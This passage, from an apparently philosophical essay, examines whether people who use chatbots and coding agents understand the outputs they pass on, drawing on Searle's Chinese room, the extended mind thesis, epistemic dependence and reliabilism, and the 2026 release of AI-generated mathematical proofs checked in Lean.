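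"Epistemia" is a useful name for a real risk, but its definition combines skipping the judging with feeling that one knows, and these can occur separately. One of Oertel and colleagues' participants described checking a generated program as "tests pass, zap, done" and added that the rest was a problem for their future self. This person had skipped most of the judging but had no illusion of understanding the code. Ten of the participants admitted to checking generated code only superficially. They knew they were relying on the output, perhaps unwisely, so the term is better kept for people who both skip the judging and feel that they know.

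Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their account on the claim that language models do not form beliefs. But a user could get the same feeling of knowing from accepting a well-informed friend's fluent answer without thinking about it.

### Opacity, effort and ghostwriters

Nobody in these experiments could see how the model had produced its output, but people's understanding still depended greatly on how they used the tool. This suggests that opacity was not the main reason for their poor understanding. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the students with the agent and the students with the chatbot used the same model. The two chatbots in the Turkish classrooms were equally opaque to the students, but GPT Base harmed their later work and GPT Tutor largely did not.

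The experiment by Oertel and colleagues also supports this conclusion. For two of its three tasks, the code that participants had never seen came from a language model, as did the code they had requested. They knew no more about how the model had produced the unseen code than about how it had produced the requested code, but they generally understood the requested code much better. They had read the task in order to solve it, written requests and tested the replies. One participant claimed that human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, not knowing that a model had written it.

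The losses in these studies seem to come mostly from users doing less of the work. The work that matters is deciding what the program should do, finding out why it fails and asking about unclear parts, rather than typing, as Shen and Tamkin found. A tool can leave that work to users or take it over, regardless of how much they know about its inner workings. None of the experiments shows that opacity is harmless, though, because none gave one group more information about the model's computation than another.

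If effort is what matters, a human ghostwriter should have much the same effect as a chatbot. If the ChatGPT group in Kosmyna and colleagues' study had sent their essay questions to a hired writer instead, they would probably have been no better at quoting the essays, since they still would not have composed the sentences. The search engine group also took material from outside, but they wrote the essays themselves, and Stanković and colleagues note that they did not differ significantly in quoting from the group with no tools.

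Shen and Tamkin did not compare AI with human help and suggest that others should. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* comes close to that comparison. It compared hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors and no hints among 274 people doing mathematics exercises. People improved by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% with none. The improvement was larger with ChatGPT's hints than with the tutors' hints, but the difference could be due to chance. The title's claim of equivalence is too strong, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The study also concerns help with problems that people were learning to solve, rather than finished work of the kind a ghostwriter hands over.

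A ghostwriter might still leave her client better informed than a chatbot would, because she can explain why she chose one argument over another and may know that the client's teacher dislikes a certain book. But a ghostwriter who delivers the essay and then ignores all messages gives her client less information than a chatbot that answers questions about the subject. To separate the effect of the kind of author from the effect of being able to ask questions, researchers could give everyone the same essay, tell some people that a person wrote it and others that a chatbot did, and let half of each group question a source that gives the same answers in both groups. If the people who could ask questions understood the essay better, and their beliefs about who wrote it made no difference, then the chance to ask would matter more than the kind of author.

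Even that experiment would leave out outputs like the office manager's list of likely late payers, which contains no reasoning to study. An experiment with lists like hers might show that careful users understand no more than careless ones.

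## Can a person and a tool understand together?

In most of the experiments on AI-assisted work, researchers took the tool away before asking people to explain anything. A user might object that this is unfair. With the chatbot open, the office manager can find out what each line of her query does, adapt it for October and track down a missing customer. She might claim that she and the chatbot understand the query together, even if she does not understand it alone. Defenders of strong AI answered Searle in much the same way.

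### The systems reply

Searle describes the systems reply as the view that the man in the room does not understand the story, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey compares the man to a computer's central processor, which is only one component of the machine.

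The reply relies on the fact that a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing, such as squirting chemicals at its neighbours. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English. So the man's ignorance does not show whether the system understands, and Searle complained that his opponents simply insisted that it must.

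The same holds for a user and a model. Together they may understand an output that the user does not understand alone, but we need further reason to think they do. The manager's query seems to provide one. To explain why it is correct, someone needs to know what its last line does and how the staff record payments. If the chatbot can supply the first fact and the manager knows only the second, they have the whole explanation between them.

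However, either the manager or the chatbot still has to combine the two facts. If the manager does it, she understands the query herself. If she types her fact into the chat and cannot follow the chatbot's explanation, at most the chatbot understands the query. The pair does not seem to understand anything beyond what one of them understands alone.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe an imaginary jury whose members are replaced every morning. Each new panel works from the notes that earlier panels left. The jury reaches a verdict, although no juror ever grasps the whole case. They use the jury as an analogy for the inside of a language model, where many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to one answer. A user and a chatbot could likewise reach a sound result without anyone grasping all the reasons for it. But if the defendant asked why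 he had been convicted, no juror could fully explain.

The user also contributes less to the pair than the man does to the room. If the man stops working, the room produces no more answers. The woman who wrote to her supplier could have left her desk after typing her message, and the model would still have produced the Chinese. The systems reply would therefore give most of the credit for understanding to the model and the computers that run it, with or without her.

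### Memorising the rule book

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rules and still understands no Chinese. He concluded that the system does not understand Chinese either, because it is now just a part of the man.

This assumes that if a person does not understand something, no part of him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from Jack Copeland, who says that modules in our brains solve tensor equations to let us catch cricket balls. Most people who can catch could not solve such an equation on paper. Cole and Ned Block argue similarly that the man who has memorised the rules would be like someone with multiple personalities, one of whom understands only English and another only Chinese. The English speaker's failure to understand the answers would not show that the Chinese speaker failed too.

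Searle had considered a version of this objection and replied that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. He was right to ask for evidence of a second understander beyond good answers, since he had devised the example to cast doubt on that kind of evidence. But Cole and Block are right that the man's report that he understands no Chinese does not rule out a second understander.

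The user does not need to settle this dispute. Suppose the woman with the supplier had memorised the entire model that translated her message. If Searle is right, nobody in her head would understand the Chinese. If Cole and Block are right, somebody would, but not the woman herself. If having the model in her head would not make her understand the message, having it on her phone will not either.

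In practice, she could not memorise a model. Learning a billion weights at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 95 years. Qwen3-32B, the fairly small model that Oertel and colleagues used in their programming experiment, has about 32 billion weights, which would take her about 3,000 years. She would then have to do the arithmetic in her head.

Mark Sprevak, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, objects to the assumption that any system, including Searle in his room, can run any computer program. Even if thought experiments may ignore practical limits, ignoring them here makes it harder to be sure what someone who memorised the program would understand. Most people have learned a list by heart without understanding it, so they can imagine doing the same with rules about restaurants. But nobody has held billions of numbers in mind and applied them fast enough to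 keep up a conversation. A being who could do that might notice patterns in the numbers that we would miss.

If researchers have found the rule that a model has learned, people can memorise that rule, which is much shorter than the model's weights. A patient reader could learn in an afternoon the method used by the network that adds by turning around a circle. She would then understand how the network adds, which she would not get from memorising its weights. Nobody has a summary like this for most of what a chatbot does.

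If a user memorises a chatbot's explanation of her query but cannot apply it when the query or the office changes, she is like Searle's memoriser on a small scale.

### Otto's notebook

Searle imagined the man memorizing the rule book. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues instead that part of a person's mind can be outside her head. Clark and Chalmers think that if we would count a process as thinking when it happens in the brain, we should count it as thinking wherever it happens. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the turning on the screen helps them think.

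Brie Gertler separates this claim about processing from a more contentious one about beliefs. To support the second claim, Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he reads in the notebook that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. His counterpart Inga remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

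They list four features that make Otto's case so clear:

1. He rarely acts without the notebook when its information would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether information stored outside the head must meet their fourth criterion, that the person consciously endorsed it in the past, to count as a belief. They also think the internet would probably fail several of their criteria, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them.

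A chatbot can come close to meeting the first condition. Some people now consult one before almost any decision at work, and Clark and Chalmers allow for occasional interruptions, such as when Otto showers without his notebook. But Otto's notebook gives the same address every time he opens it, while a chatbot may answer the same question differently tomorrow, by chance or because its developer has updated it. This variation makes it hard to say what a user believes before she asks.

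It also meets the second condition fairly well, because typing a question takes only a few seconds. But the user needs to know what to ask. The manager will not ask about instalments if it has not occurred to her that they matter.

The third condition, automatic endorsement, is the most problematic. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto does not check his notebook's facts, but that people should check a language model's answers. They cite research from 2024 in which models mostly reported 80–100% confidence whether their answers were right or wrong. A user can therefore meet the condition only by carelessly accepting answers without checking them. They conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended", and prefer the term "AI extender", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which does not require automatic endorsement.

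The fourth condition helps explain why Otto can safely trust his notebook so much. He wrote the address in it himself because he had accepted it, whereas the manager has never seen the chatbot's newest answer, let alone accepted it. A folder of queries that she has already checked and saved would be much more like Otto's notebook than the chatbot is.

A tool could meet all four conditions without giving its user understanding. Otto's notebook gives him the belief that the museum is on 53rd Street, but not an understanding of why it is there.

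### Extended, or something else?

Clark returned to the extended mind in *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025), which describes Digital Andy, a system that uses a language model to answer questions about his philosophy. Passages from 58 of his publications, almost a million words in all, are stored outside the model. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the request it sends to one of OpenAI's models. The store resembles Otto's notebook, with the model in Otto's place. Yet Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system. Their conclusion is about a model and its store, not a user and a chatbot, but it suggests that access to a store of useful information is not enough to make a system extended.

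Some philosophers think that generative AI needs a different description. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for something between work a person directs from within and processes that extend outside her. A writer who types half a sentence and accepts the chatbot's ending might be an example. Nyholm (2023) distinguishes between AI that extends people's minds and AI that lets them behave in "artificially intelligent ways". The second description fits the woman with the supplier, who can now behave like someone who writes Chinese.

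Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further than Clark and Chalmers. In *Position*, they argue that we should treat AI as part of the self, and a person and her AI as a single unit for gaining knowledge. In their account, the person sets the goals, interprets the context and judges the results, while the AI finds patterns and draws inferences quickly. They also warn of a "hollowed mind", someone who appears productive but can no longer govern her own tools. So they defend the unit only if the person can still judge what the AI contributes, which a user who is relaying an output cannot do.

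### If the model understands

In the virtual mind reply, some of Searle's critics argue that the understanding belongs to a new agent, rather than to the man or the system. They say a running program can create such an agent, much as a games console can create a character. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one console runs both a clever character who understands Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The console cannot have both sets of traits, so they must belong to the characters.

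Cole makes a similar point about the room. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not describe the room operator, so if anyone understands the questions, it is someone else. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that if the whole population of India carried out the steps, it would be very implausible that a disembodied understanding arose without affecting any of their minds. But Cole's neurons would find our understanding implausible for the same reason. The virtual mind reply therefore shows that a second mind is possible, but gives no evidence that one exists.

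In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend a present-day view similar to this reply. They argue that the characters people meet in chatbots could be real minds, which emerge as the user and the model each form a picture of what the other is thinking. They are responding to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that such characters exist only in the user's imagination. He points out that several models may produce the replies in a single conversation.

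On Keeling and Street's view, the user helps to create the mind of the character she is talking to. The character would have its own beliefs and intentions, so the user might not share its understanding. Similarly, one person in a conversation may help another to understand something that the helper does not understand.

If the chatbot or its character understands Chinese, the woman is like a diplomat who speaks through an expert interpreter. She can ask why the interpreter chose a word, and she may learn a good deal, but she still depends on what the interpreter tells her.

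### Taking the tool away

One way to find out what a person contributes is to take the tool away and ask them to explain the output, defend it against an objection and repair it when something changes. The manager, for example, might have to tell a clerk why the query works, answer a customer who says he has paid, and adapt the query once the firm starts to accept instalments. If she can do all this alone, she understands the query, however she got it.

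*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app and doesn't question its instructions as long as the journey seems to go well. She finds her way around the city very competently with the app, but could barely navigate without it. This shows that she does not know the way herself, whatever we say about the driver and the app together.

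Clark and Chalmers would object to using the test to decide where a mind ends. Removing the external part of a system lowers its performance, but so would removing part of a brain. If a surgeon destroyed Inga's memory of the museum's address, that would not show that she had never known it. This objection is right, so failing the test cannot prove that the chatbot was never part of the user's mind. The test can still show what the user can do without the chatbot, and Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities we carry around with us are "of interest in [their] own right".

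They also raise the more practical difficulty that people use pen and paper for long multiplication and rely on accountants and collaborators. A scientist without her pen, paper and colleagues might fail the test too, though nobody would say that she does not understand her work.

Losing pen and paper affects the scientist less than it first seems. Without them, many people could not work out that 347 × 86 is 29,842, but they would still understand the method well enough to explain that you multiply 347 by 6, then by 80, and add the results. An examiner who wants to find out how much depends on the chatbot can let the scientist keep the paper and the manager keep her manual and notes. If she has copied a chatbot's explanation into them, the examiner should ask something that the explanation does not cover.

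Colleagues are a harder case. A biologist who leaves the statistics to a colleague may be unable to defend them by herself. By the test, she does not understand that part of the work, which is correct, and many biologists would admit it. But she can still truthfully say "we understand it", because the statistician understands the analysis and can correct her if she misdescribes it. If she replaces the statistician with a chatbot, she herself understands no more than before, but whether "we understand it" is true now depends on whether the chatbot understands the analysis.

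We could instead test the person and the tool as a pair, with the tool switched on, but a good explanation from the pair may be weak evidence of their other abilities. In people, the abilities to explain something, predict how it will behave and diagnose its faults usually go together, so a good explanation is evidence of the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is unsafe for language models, in which separate mechanisms may support separate abilities. A chatbot might explain the manager's query perfectly and then make a mistake in repairing it. If she could not spot the mistake, the pair's good explanation would have misled her about what they could do together.

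How well a person does may also change as she gets used to a tool. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures did not fall significantly. By contrast, reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Margondai and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that generative AI might be different because it takes over composing ideas as well as storing information and calculating. A doctor could also lose some skill at detecting adenomas and still understand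 why they matter.

### When one person signs

The manager now decides to send her 27 customers a signed letter threatening legal action. If she tells her employer that she and the chatbot understand the query, she may mean that they can answer questions about it while the chatbot is available. That might be a good reason to let her keep using the query. But this shared ability is less useful when a customer calls to ask why he is on the list, because he wants a reason she is prepared to defend.

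Telakivi and colleagues distinguish a collective agent, which is two or more agents acting together, from an extended agent, which is one person with a tool as part of her. They count a person with an AI extender as an extended agent because the tool does not act autonomously. On this view, the manager has no partner who could share responsibility for the letter. The tool may still affect how responsible she is, since they argue that an extender can strengthen or weaken a person's ability to choose and to act on reasons.

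Coding agents fit this description less well because they can edit a user's files without waiting for her approval. Someone might therefore call the user and her agent a team, but when a team claims to understand its work, we still don't know which member understands which part, and the member who signs the work may understand very little of it.

The manager could honestly say that the chatbot wrote the query and that she checked the resulting list against her folder of unpaid bills, but she could not honestly promise to explain the query in court. If the customers' lawyers are likely to ask how the firm made the list, she should either learn how the query works or ask the database administrator to check it and take responsibility for it.

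## Relying on results one cannot explain

If the database administrator checks the office manager's query and takes responsibility for it, she will send her 27 letters because she trusts him, not because she can explain the query. People could hardly live without this kind of reliance. She also trusts her accountant about tax and her doctor about her blood pressure, and she would probably do worse if she worked everything out for herself.

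### Hardwig's chain of trust

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He suspects he lacks the mathematical ability to follow the evidence for relativity, however long he tried.

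Hardwig argues that a layman has good reasons to believe a claim if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. He thinks this holds even when the layman could not have done the expert's research, cannot judge its quality and might not understand it. Otherwise, the more a society found out, the less rational its members would be, because each of them could check a smaller share of what they believed. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. For example, a patient whose doctors disagree should not read a little about the illness and then diagnose himself. He can ask other doctors which of his own doctors is better, but then he is relying on those other doctors too.

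Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in their own paper. Hardwig suggests that a person may be able to know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or even fully understanding it, or that only the group may know it, in which case each member should say "we know" instead of "I know". Either way, an author who cannot explain a number does not understand why it is correct.

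The formula applies only if the chain of people who trust one another ends with somebody who has the evidence, because the layman's trust adds nothing to the case for the claim. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects Hardwig's view that the layman has no evidence of his own. It seems natural to count a good doctor's word as evidence for her diagnosis, but her word is good evidence only because of what she has examined and learned. The condition therefore holds even if Almassi is right.

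The manager's query meets the condition because the administrator understands why it is correct, but the manager's list of likely late payers may not. She trusts the company that sold her the model, and the company trusts its tests, but there may be nobody who can explain why a particular customer will pay late. Someone may know how often the model's earlier predictions came true, but that is evidence about the tool and only indirectly about the customer.

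### Trusting a process by its results

Computational reliabilism holds that evidence about a tool can be enough to justify believing its results. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this view for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They built on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. Similarly, Durán and Formanek say, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

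In Goldman's theory, people need not know that the process is reliable, as long as it is. Durán and Formanek think this is too lenient for science, because it cannot explain why scientists spend so much effort testing their methods. They require researchers to have reasons for thinking a method reliable, and they name four places to find them:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
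- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether several quite different models give the same result.
- **A history of successes and failures** with similar methods.
- **Expert knowledge,** which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

They regard verification and validation as stronger sources of reliability because both rest on mathematics, but offer no way to measure how much reliability each source provides.

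Doboszewski and Elder note that Durán has since extended the view to AI. Some of these sources are weaker when applied to AI. Engineers can verify that a computer multiplies a model's weights correctly, but they can't verify the weights themselves, because a learned program has no equations about late payment to check them against. Validation still works if somebody records which customers paid late.

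Robustness analysis needs models that differ from one another. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic, one that represents individual Italians and their contacts and one built on how people move between populations. Agreement between models this different is informative. Agreement between three chatbots may be less informative, because chatbots learn from much of the same writing. If each were wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong on only one question in 8,000, but if they all made the same mistakes, asking three would be no better than asking one.

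Durán and Formanek also admit that a simulation may depend on another program, such as a random number generator, and that the simulation's results are worthless if that program is faulty. So each reliable process needs other reliable processes behind it, and they cannot say where the chain ends, whereas Hardwig's chain ends with a person who has the evidence.

Doboszewski and Elder, who write about images of black holes, recommend using other methods alongside an opaque one. They would trust the opaque method only where the others provide independent checks on its results, and where such checks exist they see little need to make it explainable. This is sensible advice for astronomers who have several ways to process the same observations. The manager can check the query against her folder of unpaid bills, but she has no second method for predicting who will pay late, so she has to wait and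 see who does.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

The philosopher Alex John London uses examples from medicine to argue for trusting results over explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people think doctors should have withheld these drugs until researchers could explain them.

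London also points out how often medical explanations have been wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from coming back, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of two vitamin A-related supplements to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of those people were getting cancer and dying. A patient would have been better off with an unexplained treatment that had passed a trial than with a well-explained one that had not.

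London adds that doctors' judgment is opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses may be unable to say exactly why, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. If hospitals accept this from doctors, rejecting a more accurate program for being opaque would be inconsistent. London recommends that hospitals test such programs against current practice and use each one only for the decision on which it has passed.

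An example he discusses shows why that last requirement matters. Researchers trained a neural network on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

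London replies that the network was right about what happens to asthmatic patients under normal care. A hospital could use it to find patients who need more than normal care, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who can go home. He concludes that people must be clear about which question they can answer with the data. That is true, but a hospital that had seen only the network's accuracy score would have had no reason to suspect a problem, since the score was better than the readable model's. Somebody had to notice how asthma affected the network's predictions. A careful trial might also have revealed the problem, though possibly with some harm to the patients.

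The comparison with drugs works best for a tool that does one job, such as detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina, and much less well for a general chatbot. A regulator approves a drug for particular conditions after trials on patients who have them, but nobody has tested the manager's chatbot on invoice queries for her office's database.

### When the record no longer applies

Even a good record on the right task is evidence only about conditions like those in which it was collected. Durán and Formanek themselves claim only that a reliable process will probably be reliable again in a similar situation, and it is hard to judge whether a situation is similar when the tool is opaque. Someone who knows how a liquid thermometer works can predict that it will fail below the liquid's freezing point. The manager doesn't know which features of the old payment records her model relies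 on, so she can't tell whether a change at the office, such as a switch to payment by instalments, makes the model's past record irrelevant.

The cancer classifier showed that a high score can depend on an irrelevant detail in the images. Ratti adds that changing a few pixels in an image, too few for a person to notice, can cause a network to misclassify it. Scientists find such attacks hard to anticipate because the network's computation is so complex.

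The record may also be too short to show how accurate a tool is. Suppose a tool was right in 95 of 100 checked cases. Even if those cases were a fair sample, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere between about 89% and 98%, which means its error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

An AI tool's track record may also come from a different model than the one now in use. Aspirin is the same compound every year, but a developer can replace a model overnight, sometimes without users being able to tell (the update opacity that Ferrario and Hatherley describe). Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that when developers retrain a model every few weeks or months, reviewers may not finish examining one version before the next replaces it.

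Wood and Rebera think human judgment can make up for some of this. In one of their examples, a security service uses an opaque system to flag possible threats in video, and it flags an unarmed person. An operator watches the footage, sees that the person has no weapon and takes no action. She can recognize the mistake without knowing why the system made it.

### Two clerks and a tool that gets worse

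A user who can judge an AI tool's outputs passes on fewer errors than one who can't, and she may also notice when the tool gets worse.

Suppose two clerks use the same tool, which is right 95% of the time. One cannot judge its outputs and relays them all, so 5% of what he passes on is wrong. The other checks each output and catches 80% of the errors, but wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs.

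Out of 100 outputs, she catches on average four of the five errors and passes on one. She also rejects 4.75 of the 95 correct outputs and passes on the other 90.25. About 1.1% of the 91.25 outputs she passes on are therefore wrong, and slightly more than half of the outputs she rejects are correct.

Now suppose the tool's accuracy falls to 70%, perhaps because of an update or because customers now behave differently. The same calculation gives the second column.

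| | Tool right in 95% of cases | Tool right in 70% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in what the relaying clerk passes on | 5% | 30% |
| Errors in what the checking clerk passes on | about 1.1% | about 8.3% |
| Share of outputs the checking clerk rejects | about 9% | 27.5% |

The checking clerk now passes on more errors than the relaying clerk did when the tool was working well. But she is also rejecting three times as many outputs as before, which she would notice within a hundred cases, and she can stop using the tool or report the problem. The relaying clerk sees no change in his work and will find out about the problem when other people complain.

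The warning works only if she can recognise the new errors. Suppose she catches only 20% of errors after the change, because the new mistakes look more plausible than the old ones. She would then reject 9.5% of outputs, hardly more than before, and about 26.5% of those she passed on would be wrong. Newer tools may well make fewer mistakes but leave the ones that are hardest to see, so a steady rejection rate is only weak evidence that the outputs are reliable.

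An organisation can get some of the same protection without every user understanding the outputs. If an expert checks 50 of the relaying clerk's cases each month, she should find two or three errors while the tool is working well and about 15 after it gets worse. This is much cheaper than training everyone, and for routine work it may be the best arrangement. It also means the chain of trust ends with someone who can explain why the answers she checked were right or wrong.

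### More output than anyone can read

AI tools can increase the amount of work to check much faster than employers can hire people to check it. Suppose the checking clerk has time for 100 outputs a day. If the tool produces 400, she can pass on the other 300 unread or hold them back. If she passes them on, she sends out about 391 outputs in total, of which 16, or about 4.1%, are wrong. With 1,000 outputs a day, the error rate would be about 4.6%. She is as skilled as before, but her results are now almost the same as those of the clerk who cannot judge any of the outputs.

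She could try to check faster, but she would probably catch fewer errors. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgment as a finite resource, which fits her situation well. They also warn that putting a person "in the loop", where she must approve each step, does not guarantee that she can intervene usefully. She may not understand the system well enough, she may be inclined to accept whatever it recommends, or the system may be too fast for her, as in high-frequency share trading.

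The problem is worse with code because programs build on earlier code. If a coding agent writes 10,000 lines in a day and a programmer can carefully review 300 lines an hour, she needs more than 33 hours to review one day's work. If she skips the review, the next day's code will depend on functions she has not read, so even a short addition may be hard for her to judge. In the experiments described earlier, people remembered and understood less of short programs that an AI tool had helped them write, even though they had time to read every line.

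Another program could do the reviewing. It may catch many mistakes, but a user who relies on it is like Hardwig's layman asking one expert about another: he has better grounds for his trust, but he still has to trust. If the reviewing program is also a learned one, its own record has all the limits described above. The situation is different if people wrote the reviewing program and can explain exactly what it checks, as is true of some programs mathematicians have.

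### Proofs that no one has read

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their strategy was to suppose that some maps need five colours and derive a contradiction from the smallest of them. They drew up a list of arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one. They also showed that any map containing one of these arrangements can be shrunk to a smaller map so that, if four colours are enough for the smaller map, they are enough for the original. Four colours must be enough for the smaller map, because the original is the smallest that needs five. They would then be enough for the original too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five, so no such map exists.

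To establish the four-colour theorem, a computer checked well over a thousand arrangements, far too many for a person to check. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether mathematicians should call the result a proof. They had always been able to survey a proof, meaning that one of them could check it from beginning to end, but nobody had done this for the four-colour theorem. Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the theorem was either trusting a kind of experiment, with a computer as the apparatus, or changing what "proof" means. Durán and Formanek use the same idea of surveying a proof when they define opacity.

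Georges Gonthier answered part of this worry in 2005 by completing a version of the proof that the proof-checking program Coq could verify. This leaves very little doubt that the theorem is true. But the explanation of why four colours are enough has not changed since 1976. Apart from the general strategy, it is that every arrangement on a long list turns out to work.

Many mathematicians now use a language called Lean, in which every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A fairly small program, written by people, checks that it does. The check is the same whoever or whatever produced the proof, which makes Lean very useful for checking the work of AI tools. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the checker and the computer that runs it, but not the model.

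Lean checks a proof only against the statement written in Lean, which may not be the one mathematicians care about. Suppose a statement mistakenly covers only even prime numbers greater than 2. There are no such numbers, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A person still has to read the definitions and the statement to decide whether they match what was intended, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

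This became urgent in practice in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the results filled 249 pages and each came with a Lean proof. Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, each of which may include a main result with its consequences or alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Mathematicians may need months or years to review one major result.

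Only some of this work has passed Lean's check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. The total fell from 722 to 719 when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. It acknowledges that results without a formal version could contain errors, and says it will add more formal proofs and keep a record of corrections.

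Mathematicians have not confirmed some of the claims, including the best-known ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists three of these. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. Another is said to settle the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. The third would rule out zeros of the Riemann zeta function with real part greater than 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis.

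Hardwig allows a layman to discount an expert who has a stake in the answer, and OpenAI has one. This hardly matters for results with a Lean proof, because anybody can rerun the check. For the other results, outsiders need the judgment of mathematicians who have no stake. OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to publish the manuscripts, but International Business Times says that the group has not endorsed the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the group as independent but also says that OpenAI formed it. The group had urged AI companies to disclose the prompts behind such results, but OpenAI did not publish them.

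Even if the proofs are correct, mathematicians still want to understand them. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the advisory group called the release the start of a process and said people need time to understand the work and fit it into what mathematicians already know. Mathematicians cannot learn from a Lean check which idea made a proof succeed, whether that idea would work on other problems, or whether the result is new or important. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results of this kind, and to improve the citations and explanations in later releases.

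The four-colour proof's list of more than a thousand cases is hard for anyone to understand, even with plenty of time, but most of the new manuscripts may contain ordinary arguments that a specialist could learn from if she had the time. OpenAI says that an earlier result from one of its models, a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, has already inspired further work. If so, people learned more from that disproof than that the conjecture was false.

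Until specialists have read the manuscripts, a mathematician may use one of the checked theorems in her own work, much as Hardwig's scientists use one another's results. She can be more certain of the theorem than they usually are of those results. But scientists who trace a result back should eventually reach a person who can explain it, while she may find only a file that passed a check. The evidence is public, and in principle she could follow any step in it, but no one may have done so yet.

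### What European law asks of an overseer

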